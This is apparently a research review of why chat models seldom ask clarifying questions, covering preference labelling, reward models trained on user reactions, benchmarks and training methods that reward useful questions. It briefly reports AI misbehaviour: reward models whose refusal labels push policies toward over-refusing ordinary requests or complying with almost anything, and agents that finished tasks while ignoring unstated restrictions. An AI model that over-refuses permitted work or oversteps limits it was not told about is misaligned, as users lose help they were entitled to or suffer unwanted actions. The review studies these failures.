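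Worked examples in a spec could help a judge with close calls like this. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples in the October Spec, so they teach little about difficult cases. A human or model judge that relies on such examples will have to decide those cases by its own preferences.

OpenAI said in October that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec and that it was exploring new training methods to teach the core values. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented tests of how well models follow the Spec. A related problem is that when a developer revises its standard, some old preference labels become wrong, because they record judgements made under the earlier version.

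### Learning from users' reactions

The user who asked for a reply is often the person best placed to judge it. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' follow-up messages, without any preference pairs. They used WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort the follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

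In a sample of 10,000 users' next messages, about 82% expressed no clear view of the previous reply, 17% were negative and only 1% positive. To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement. They also relabelled some neutral cases as positive if the user had expressed approval within two turns while discussing something similar. After discarding the remaining neutral cases, they had about 186,000 replies, each with a score from 1 to 4.

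The reward model estimates the probabilities that a reply deserves a rating above 1, above 2 and above 3, then adds one to their sum to get the reward. Estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a reward of 2.7. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on a hard test of choosing the correct reply despite misleading style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a widely used general test, it scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best of the eight. Reward models also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users, a number that small teams of labellers cannot match.

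Users' reactions are better evidence about some of the three behaviours than others. A user who writes "I asked for grams" supplies an error correction, and the reward model can learn which instruction the reply broke because its input includes the earlier conversation. An answer to a clarifying question, such as "It's for a retirement party", is less informative. It continues the conversation, which might count as engagement, but it doesn't show whether the user found the question useful or tiresome.

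Refusals are the hardest case, because a user may be annoyed by a refusal that was correct. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b review the negative reactions and decide whether each refusal had been correct. This changed about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model with and without the corrections, and had each version choose between replies to sensitive prompts, where refusing was right, and to ordinary prompts, where helping was right.

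| Reward model | Correct on sensitive prompts | Correct on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Peng and colleagues present the check as an improvement, and it is one when averaged over the two kinds of prompt, but it lowered performance on ordinary requests by 25 points. A policy trained on the corrected reward model could easily learn to over-refuse, while one trained on the uncorrected model could learn to comply with almost anything. The choice between those outcomes depended on a few hundred decisions by another company's language model, not by users, about which refusals were justified.

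### Do the labels record real preferences?

Better judges help only if they have a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. The paper draws on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people asked the same political questions months apart gave close to random answers on some issues. People with no view will still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference only when asked, so it depends on the wording of the question or the order of the options.

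Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent each annotator was in two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were just noise around the same average, removing those annotators should have moved the ratings much less. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency pushes judgements in a particular direction.

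This kind of bias matters more than random noise, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 70% of labels on unclear prompts come from people with a real view, who prefer a clarifying question 52% of the time. The other 30% come from people with no view, who pick the question only 30% of the time because the attempted answer looks like more work went into it. Overall, the question wins 45.4% of comparisons. Under the earlier formula, with β at 0.1 and a model that starts by asking 20% of the time, training only on labels from people with a real view would raise the rate of asking to about 36%, while training on all the labels would lower it to about 4%. If the people with no view had chosen at random, the question would have won 51.4% of comparisons and the rate would still have risen.

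One answer to this criticism is that an unstable choice can still carry information. If an annotator picks reply A in three out of four settings, that is a weak preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences formed on the spot and agree that people have stable views when one reply is clearly better. They object to treating every label alike. They propose repeating some items, rewording them and changing their order, then giving less weight to answers that change.

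Their figures also don't establish who is right. Removing inconsistent annotators changes whose opinions the data contain as well as how reliable they are, so a verdict that changes as a result isn't necessarily more accurate. The 18.6% applies to judgements of harm, which bear on refusals, and doesn't measure how stable people's views are on whether a model should have asked a question.

Another problem, which consistency checks miss, is that annotators may define "helpful" differently. One may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, another ready to act on, and each can apply their own definition consistently. Someone who wants a reply they can act on will tend to mark down clarifying questions, and they disagree with the others about what the word means. This calls for better instructions, because a more sophisticated way of averaging the labels would still combine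 judgments based on different definitions.

### What gives a label its weight?

Even when a preference is stable and clearly expressed, a developer still needs a reason to act on it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for annotators. They may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it is mistaken.

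The role given to annotators affects how a developer should run the whole process. If they extend the designers' judgement, they should be people likely to agree with the designers, who can check the annotators' answers against their own. If they supply evidence, they should be people who know the subject, such as medicine, or a cross-section of the public when the subject is public attitudes. If they have authority to decide, they must be a random or representative group, and the developer must agree to accept their decisions. A 60 to 40 split on whether a reply is offensive may be error if annotators are meant to reproduce the designers' view, but it is a finding if they are supplying evidence about community standards.

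InstructGPT mostly fits the extension model. Ouyang and colleagues chose labellers partly for how well their rankings agreed with the researchers', wrote the labellers' instructions and ruled on hard cases. They said they were showing that the technique could align a model to a particular group, not claiming that researchers, labellers or customers were the right source of preferences. They therefore did not present their 40 contractors as representative of humanity, but they left open whose preferences a model used by the public should follow.

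The authority model is the most ambitious of the three, and Coyne considers several objections to it. One is that annotators only report whether a reply is harmful or helpful, which gives designers evidence rather than orders. He replies that hard, open-ended cases often have no independent answer to report, so choosing a reply is closer to making a decision. Another objection is that annotators cannot have authority over the designers who hire and instruct them. Coyne responds that governments set up independent agencies and then accept their rulings. The comparison depends on a real commitment by the developer, and he concedes that developers seldom make one explicitly.

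He recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and choose the appropriate role for annotators in each. Whether a reply kept to metric units is a fact that any careful reader can check. The people who have to answer clarifying questions can give the best evidence of whether one was worth the interruption. Where a model should draw the line on refusals is partly a dispute about values, so it is the strongest candidate for a representative panel. Peng and colleagues divided the work similarly, trusting users on most replies and overruling them on some refusals, but they let a language model make the final decision.

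## Why do chat models so rarely ask clarifying questions?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it acknowledged that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant. Chat models still do this four years later. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, gave vague requests to seven models, and none responded with a question more than 11% of the time.

### How often do models ask?

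The researchers built their benchmark, VagueBench, from more than 100,000 requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. They kept 4,930 that gave plenty of detail and wrote two vaguer versions of each. In one example, a user wants help summarising an article into five bullet points about its economic implications. The first version leaves out the task but keeps the details: "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The second says only "Help me work on this article". On average, the first version keeps 77% of the information in the original and the second keeps 19%.

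The test set has 250 requests, each in all three versions. A second language model, called a user simulator, plays the user. It has the complete request but reveals a missing piece of information only if the tested model asks for it. The table shows how often each model's first reply was a question.

| Model | Task unclear, details kept | Task unclear, most details missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
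| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8% | 1.2% |

When a request lacked details as well as a clear task, only GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions much more often. Guessing made the answers worse. VagueBench scores final answers from 0 to 1 on how well they cover what the user wanted, with deductions for details the model invented. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete requests, 0.49 when only the task was unclear, and 0.38 when most of the details were also missing.

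The requests all came from one assistant's English-language traffic, and the simulated user always gave a straight answer to a relevant question, which real people don't always do. The simulated answers affect how much a question achieves, but not the rates in the table, which depend only on the model's first reply. A more serious problem is that some of these requests may not have needed a question. Two people checked 100 of the vague ones and said that nearly all did, but they could also see the complete requests, so they would notice that the word "summarize" was missing. Someone who saw only the vague version, with its five bullet points and economic focus, might reasonably write a summary.

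VagueBench doesn't cover the strongest current models. The closest measurements for those come from agents, which use software to carry out tasks as well as chat. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds requested web tasks in their own words and often left something out. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked the user a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. The other seven models asked in 5% or less.

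How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its context and tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 versions, in four harnesses on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. On average, the models asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. The weights were the same in every harness, so training alone can't explain how often the models asked. The agents did worst when the request left out a restriction on what they were allowed to do. They finished 77.5% of those tasks, but no run both finished the task and respected the unstated restriction.

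More thinking doesn't seem to make models ask more questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gave models ambiguous programming tasks, and nearly all the models asked fewer questions than the tasks required. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer with thinking mode on than with it off.

### What the labeller doesn't see

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that chat models rarely ask clarifying questions because of how developers collect preference labels. A labeller judges only the next message. A direct answer is complete at that point, even if it assumes something the user never said, but the labeller never sees the rest of the exchange that a clarifying question starts.

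If 40% of the people who send the earlier request for a speech on Saturday want a wedding speech, a well-written wedding speech fails the other 60%, while a question followed by an equally well-written speech fails hardly anyone. But the labeller can't check which occasion the user meant, and has to compare the wedding speech with the question alone, which contains no speech. An AI judge comparing the same two messages has the same problem, so replacing the human labellers would not remove the bias.

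Zhang, Knox and Choi present this explanation as speculation. It fits their finding that models give better final answers when the labels used to train them take the user's next reply into account. But simulated users supplied those labels, so the experiment can't show how people at AI companies judged real questions.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) offers a more direct test, because it followed a model through its training stages. The researchers counted three kinds of "grounding acts", the moves people use to check that they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions that ask for more information, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took conversations between people and, at each turn of the teacher, the persuader or the person giving emotional support, had a model write the message instead. In the support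 conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3% of their messages and GPT-3.5 never did.

The researchers then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and saved ten versions during each stage of training. They measured how well each version's grounding acts agreed with those of humans, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Supervised fine-tuning had no measurable effect on agreement. Agreement fell as DPO training went on, with a correlation of −0.78 between the amount of training and agreement on clarifying questions.

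This supports the diagnosis less than it first appears to, because agreement measures whether the model asks questions where a person would have, not how often it asks. Clarifying questions made up 0.47% of messages in the supervised model and 0.93% after DPO, a difference well within the margin of error. The agreement figures are also very uncertain because they are based on so few questions. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%, though the margins of error overlap. Shaikh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama models trained on human feedback. On average, DPO lowered the rate of grounding acts by 12.1% and agreement by 42.5%, while PPO lowered the rate by 7.0% and agreement by 39.0%.

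The training data give clearer evidence. In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used for the Mistral model, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the dispreferred ones. If questions occurred independently in the two replies of a pair, then when only one reply contained a question, that reply would have been preferred about 42% of the time. The figure would be lower if questions tended to occur in both replies. By the formula given earlier, with β at 0.1, a 42% win rate would reduce how often the model asks about unclear prompts from 20% to about 1%.

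That calculation treats every question as a clarifying question, but the count included any question in a reply, even an offer such as "Would you like another example?" UltraFeedback's preferences are also synthetic, so impatient human labellers can't have caused this gap.

The model may already ask few questions after learning by imitation. Only 11.8% of the conversations in UltraChat, the dataset for the supervised stage, contained a question from the assistant. As explained earlier, reinforcement learning strengthens rare habits only slowly, even when the reward favours them.

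### A penalty for sounding unsure

To ask what someone means is to admit uncertainty, which reward models can penalise heavily. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, with replies that differed in how confident they sounded. On average, plain wording scored 4.03, wording that stressed confidence (such as "I'm certain it's") scored 0.82, and hedged wording (such as "I think it's") scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording means the plain reply would win 99.7% of comparisons.

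The datasets used to train that reward model showed a much milder preference against hedging. Hedges appeared in 4.5% of the preferred replies and 5.0% of the rejected ones. The reward model may have amplified this slight preference, but the two measurements aren't directly comparable, because the datasets cover all sorts of text, whereas a hedge about a capital city is a real flaw if the model knows the answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that the base models they tested hedged more often than they stressed their confidence, while the models trained with RLHF did the reverse.

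None of this measures clarifying questions directly. It matters here partly because a model can state its assumption instead of interrupting the user with a question, and the reward model gave lower scores to wording like "I'm not sure what the occasion is, so I've written this for a wedding". In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an AI's answer or look it up, based only on its opening words. People relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, nearly as often as on emphatically confident ones. A user may therefore not realise that a plain answer rests on a guess.

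### Can models tell when a request is unclear?

If reward is the main cause, models should be able to recognise unclear requests even though they don't ask about them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this with ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer instead, even the models that asked most often, from the Claude family, sought clarification on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Replies that gave an answer and then asked a question counted as asking, so the way mixed replies were classified doesn't explain the low rate.

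Su and Cardie conclude that models learn not to reveal ambiguity they can detect when revealing it earns no reward. But most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so their success on the ambiguous ones is weaker evidence that they can tell the two apart. GPT-4, by contrast, correctly labelled roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. The models had also been instructed to answer, which accounts for some of their failure to ask clarifying questions.

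Prompting experiments show the same weakness. Zhang, Bao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B an instruction that encouraged it to ask for missing information:

| Requests | Asked without the instruction | Asked with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Task unclear, details kept | 1.6% | 38.4% |
| Task unclear, most details missing | 2.0% | 47.2% |
| Complete | 1.6% | 42.8% |

Zhang, Bao and colleagues take the increase on vague requests as a sign that post-training had suppressed an ability the model already had. The increase does show that the model can readily be made to ask. But with the instruction, the model asked about complete requests more often than about requests whose task was unclear, so it was poor at telling when a question was needed. A method that plans questions by estimating how much uncertainty each would remove had the same problem, asking questions in response to 56.4% of complete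 requests. Further training can teach the distinction, as the researchers' own method, DialogGRPO, did.

Other experiments with prompts have had similar results. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. It asked few clarifying questions, and their placement matched that of human ones no better than chance.

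### When answering first is better

Not asking is sometimes sensible, because a question makes the user read, think and type before getting anything useful. In a sample of 5,000 real requests, Zhang, Bao and colleagues judged that more than half lacked critical information, so a model that asked whenever such information was missing would delay its answer in more than half of its conversations. Many of those users would have been content with a reasonable default.

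An attempted answer can also draw out the missing information. Someone who asks for a speech and gets a wedding speech sees immediately what the model assumed and can reply "no, it's for a retirement". If the text is short, reading it may take little more effort than answering a question, and users who did want a wedding speech already have one. Asking first becomes more worthwhile when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, for example if an agent is about to send the speech to 200 people.

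A model that states its assumption, or leaves blanks for the missing facts, keeps most of the speed of answering directly and makes the guess easy to spot. VagueBench has no separate category for such replies, because it classifies the first reply as either a question or an answer. Its coverage score penalises unsupported assumptions, and it describes no exception for those the model points out. The rates in the first table therefore measure how rarely models ask, which is not quite the same as how often they mislead people.

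Asking questions doesn't always improve the result. In PersonaCUABench, the nine models asked 609 questions across 3,330 runs, and only 24% of them concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Li, Cao and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On requests in the users' own words, the share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On tasks such as ordering food or sending an email, where the user had given the full original instruction, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. In those tasks, the simulated user answered the needless question with new constraints, but the automatic checker still expected the original task, so the drop reflects the benchmark's design more than any harm from asking.

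The same study gives a rough idea of how much asking better questions could help. Among runs that scored lower than the run with the original instruction, only 17.1% lost points solely because the user had never mentioned a requirement. In 59.9%, the agent used what the user said but still got something wrong.

### How close do models come to the best policy?

Whether to ask depends on how likely the best guess is to be right and how much a question costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question costs c and settles the matter. Asking then yields 1 − c on average, while answering at once yields p, the probability that the guess is right. The model should ask whenever

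$$p < 1 - c$$

If the penalty for asking a question is 0.1, the model should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. If the penalty is 0.5, it should ask only when its best guess is more likely to be wrong than right. Single-turn labels give a poor estimate of both the penalty and the chance that the guess is right, because the labeller doesn't learn how much the user minded the question or whether the guess was right.

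*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended this reasoning to whole conversations with a benchmark called RegretBench, published in July. Each item is an ambiguous request, such as a question about the cast of *Red Dust*, a title that several films share. The benchmark secretly picks one meaning, and a simulated user answers the model's questions about it. The model scores 1 if it ends with the right meaning and 0 otherwise, minus penalties for every token it writes and for faults such as irrelevant or redundant questions.

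Regret is how much less reward the model earns than a planner that knows the possible meanings and what distinguishes them. Normalised regret divides this by the planner's advantage over answering immediately, so it is 0 for a model that matches the planner and 1 for a model that does only as well as an immediate answer.

| Model | Right meaning | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
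|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions and lost almost all the benefit of asking. K2-Think V2 wrote so much that it would have done far better by guessing.

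GPT-4.1 achieved a little over 40% of the possible gain from asking (a normalised regret of 0.58), so Ta and colleagues' description of its reward as "nearly optimal" is fair only in comparison with the other models. The planner's average reward was about 0.996, roughly 0.34 higher than GPT-4.1's. About 0.21 of that gap comes from settling on the wrong meaning, 0.11 from deductions for the words GPT-4.1 used and 0.02 from penalties. The planner loses almost no reward for words because it picks questions from a ready-made list, so no model that has to write sentences could quite match it.

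Even so, these models ask far more often than the VagueBench results suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a clarifying question for 3.6% of the vaguest requests there, but averaged more than one question per conversation here. The choice of items explains part of the difference. Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose ambiguity is visible from the wording and dropped those with one dominant reading. They kept a question about where Fort Amsterdam is, because several forts have that name, and dropped one about what Neymar is known for. The format probably matters too. In the example prompts, the model has to label each message as a question or an answer, so it must consider asking every time, whereas nothing in an ordinary chat prompts it to do so.

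The main results also come from tests with a cooperative simulated user. When the user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43, and when the user sometimes contradicted earlier answers, it fell to 0.40. The researchers also tested three models on product searches, where a model could ask about budget or intended use. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, had a normalised regret of 0.99, so asking questions was barely better than recommending a product straight away. Grok 4.1 Fast had a regret of 2.0, which means it did worse than it would have by guessing.

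## How can training reward a useful question?

The rule that a model should ask when p < 1 − c assumes that one question settles what the user meant. Often it doesn't, because the reply is vague or the model still gets the task wrong afterwards. If p is still the chance that an immediate answer is right, and q is the chance after a question, asking pays when

$$q - p > c$$

Suppose the most likely reading of a request is right half the time, and a model that asks first is right 90% of the time. Asking then raises the expected reward as long as the penalty for the question is less than 0.4 of the reward for a correct answer. If the direct answer would already be right 90% of the time, even a small penalty makes asking worse than answering directly.

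The gain also depends on which question the model asks. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question a, given the conversation so far h, as

$$V(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big]-\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

Here o is the user's reply and U(y) is how useful the outcome y is to the user. The first term is the average result if the model hears the reply and then does its best, and the second is the best average result it can get without asking. Suppose again that 40% of the people who ask for the Saturday speech want one for a wedding, and that the rest are split evenly between a retirement and a birthday. "What's the occasion?" raises the chance of success from 40% to 100%, so it is worth 0.6. "Is it for a wedding?" is worth only 0.3, because after a "no"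 the model must still guess between two equally likely occasions. "What time does it start?" is worth nothing, because the reply wouldn't change the speech.

Under this formula a question can never have negative value, so a model with no penalty for asking has no reason to stop. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests multiplying the quality of the final answer by γⁿ, where n is the number of questions and γ is below one. With γ at 0.9, a first question that raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% is worth asking because it raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.81. A second question that raises the chance to 95% would lower the expected reward to 0.77.

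Single-turn labels miss the value of a question, so training has to carry it back from the answer that follows.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi extended the preference label by one exchange and called it a double-turn preference. They tested the idea on short factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several correct answers depending on what the person meant. For each known answer, they simulated a user who wanted that answer.

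1. The model proposes six clarifying questions, and another model supplies a direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, every simulated user replies in line with the answer they have in mind.
3. A further model reads each exchange and gives a final answer.
4. A question scores the share of users whose final answer exactly matches the one they wanted. A direct answer is the same for everybody, so it scores the share of users who wanted it.
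5. The higher-scoring candidate becomes the preferred reply in a DPO pair. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer wins.

Suppose three users ask who won the football final, two meaning American football and one meaning soccer. An answer about American football is right for two of them and scores two-thirds. Asking "Which sport do you mean?" scores 1 if it leads to the right answer for all three, which beats answering directly. A worse question that leads to only two right answers also scores two-thirds, but the direct answer wins ties, so the model doesn't learn to ask questions that don't improve its answers.

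In the main experiment the models always asked a question, so the labels only had to rank the six questions against one another. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which are higher when a system finds more of the answers users wanted and adds fewer wrong ones. The single-turn reward model is Starling, a public model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of individual replies.

| Base model | Answers directly | Always asks, no preference training | Preferences from Starling | Double-turn preferences |
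|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.4 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.4 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn preferences beat Starling's by 4.4 to 5.6 points. But Starling was a general-purpose model without access to the correct answers, while the double-turn labels depended on them, so some of the advantage may come from better information rather than the extra turn. A variant that also looked ahead, but ranked questions by how probable the correct answers became, scored 27.2 with Llama 2, slightly below Starling, but beat Starling with the other two models.

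Another result suggests that the scores are too high. On questions with only one correct answer, where there was nothing to clarify, asking still raised Llama 2's F1 from 25.0 to 38.3. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this to mean that clarifying questions help models find answers in general. A simpler explanation is that the simulated user knew the answer and gave hints. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities a lot without containing it. A real person who asks a factual question usually can't give such hints.

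Training on these labels improved the models' questions far more than their decisions about when to ask. The models did much worse when they also had to make that decision. After double-turn training, they asked on 56–61% of requests and scored 24.3, 29.1 and 24.6, lower than models that always asked and had no preference training. With Llama 2, the decision to ask matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a model that asked equally often at random. The Llama 2 model was somewhat better at recognising when its own direct answer would be enough.

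### Giving each question its own credit

When a conversation contains several questions, a good final answer doesn't show which of them helped. The two best-known early methods mostly did not address this problem. In STaR-GATE (Andukuri et al., 2024), a model questions simulated people with different backgrounds and is then fine-tuned on the conversations after which it assigns the highest probability to a well-informed reply. ACT, or action-based contrastive self-training (Maximillian Chen et al., 2025), generates alternative replies at each step, such as a question and an immediate answer, and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the better one.

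Mukherjee and colleagues object that both methods discard part of the reward. STaR-GATE treats an excellent conversation the same as one that barely passed the cut-off, and ACT records only which reply was better. Mukherjee and colleagues instead keep every conversation and weight it by its reward, but their method still gives each question in a conversation the same weight.

DialogGRPO, the training method that Zhang, Bao and colleagues developed alongside VagueBench, scores each question separately. It first maps out where different questions lead. Each point on the map is a set of facts the model might have obtained so far. At each point, an outside model, GLM-5.1, is given the missing facts and proposes several questions. A simulated user answers them, and any question that uncovers a new fact leads to another point. For example, the VagueBench request "Help me work on this article" leaves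 out the task, the format and the focus. Asking about the format and then the focus leads to the same point as asking in the opposite order, so the method merges the two routes. A route ends when the model has all the missing facts, when another model judges that it has enough, or at a maximum depth.

The result is a directed graph without loops, and each question is an edge in it with its own reward:

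$$R = \alpha\min(|\Delta|,\ \delta_{\max}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_1^{(k)} - \lambda L_k\big)$$

The first term rewards the number of new facts, |Δ|, that the question uncovers, up to a cap so that one message stuffed with questions can't earn an unlimited reward. The second term is a lookahead value, averaged over K sampled continuations from the question. Each continuation is scored by how well its final answer covers what the user wanted (F₁), minus a penalty λ for each further turn. A question that uncovers nothing gets the average lookahead value for its starting point minus λ, because it wasted a turn.

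As in GRPO, the method then compares each question with the others at the same point and turns the rewards into advantages. The model learns to imitate the questions already in the graph, each weighted by exp(advantage/β), the same kind of exponential weighting as in the ideal RLHF policy. Despite the method's name, the model doesn't sample its own replies during training, so no simulated user has to respond and training takes much less compute.

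The table compares DialogGRPO with plain imitation of the best routes through the graph. Both methods start from Qwen3.5-27B, which rarely asked questions before this training. The last column shows DialogGRPO's gain in answer coverage (scored from 0 to 1) over the starting model.

| Requests | Asked after imitation | Asked after DialogGRPO | Rise in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task unclear, details kept | 82.0% | 88.4% | 0.15 |
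| Task unclear, most details missing | 85.6% | 91.2% | 0.29 |
| Complete | 6.4% | 5.2% | 0.16 |

No prompt separated vague requests from complete ones nearly this well, but most of the separation was already present after imitation, so the graph of good examples contributed more than the finer rewards did. The model probably also learned not to question complete requests from examples in which the right next step was to answer. Zhang, Bao and colleagues credit the comparison among questions instead. That seems doubtful because, as they describe it, each comparison includes only questions, and subtracting the group's average removes any sign that asking was a bad idea.

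In the last column, coverage rose by 0.16 even on complete requests, where the model hardly ever asked, so training must have improved the answers in some other way, perhaps by teaching the model to address every detail. The rise was no larger when only the task was unclear. There was a clear further gain, which asking could explain, only on requests with most details missing.

Both parts of the reward helped. Without the lookahead term, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on one kind of vague request and from 0.67 to 0.60 on the other. Each question still recovered about as many facts, but the questions were less useful for the final answer. Without the immediate term, the number of facts recovered per question fell from 0.76 to 0.68 when the task was unclear, and coverage on those requests fell to 0.60.

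The habit of asking only partly carried over to other kinds of unclear request. On factual questions with several possible meanings, the trained Qwen model asked 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. A Gemma model with the same training reached 34.4%. Noticing that a request omits something seems to be a different skill from noticing that it has several meanings.

### What can stand in for a good outcome?

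Other methods reward a question for some property that tends to make it useful. AskBench, from *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026), uses a checklist. It removes details from an exam question, so that a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain might become "a patient presents with chest pain". The removed facts form the checklist, and a judge model marks which of these facts each of the policy's questions asks for.

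| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the list | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of it | +1.0 |
| Last turn: right answer | +1.0 |
| Last turn: wrong answer | −1.0 |
| Last turn: still asking | −2.0 |

Training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on these rewards raised its accuracy on blurred questions from 33.2% to 61.5%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56.7%. When the model gave a final answer, it had first gathered every missing fact in 67.9% of conversations, up from 21.4% before training. Part of the accuracy gain is unrelated to asking, because the model also became much better at the original exam questions with nothing removed, going from 65.3% to 93.6% on the medical ones.

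A checklist requires somebody, or some model, to know in advance what is missing. CIGAsk, the method of Li, Wu and Meng, needs only the right answer and a label saying whether the request was ambiguous. It measures how much the user's reply helps a second, frozen copy of the model predict the right answer:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(\text{right answer}\mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(\text{right answer}\mid \text{without it})$$

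In one of their examples, a user asks for an operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce later tax), and the table contains figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user repeated the request, and the model answered wrongly. The trained model asked which period the user meant. If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the right figure from 20% to 60%, the information gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. The method adds 0.3 times that gain to the reward for the question. Li, Wu and Meng call the gain counterfactual because it compares the real conversation with one in which the user never replied.

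This term can only reward questions that the model does ask, so a second term handles the decision. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets nothing extra for answering one directly. The researchers removed each term in turn, with one training run for each version:

| Rewards added to the score for the final answer | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer F1 |
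|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The bonus is the main reason the model asks questions, and the information gain improves them. Freezing the second copy matters a great deal because it keeps the scoring standard fixed during training. When the model in training scored its own questions instead, F1 fell to 0.607 and it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests.

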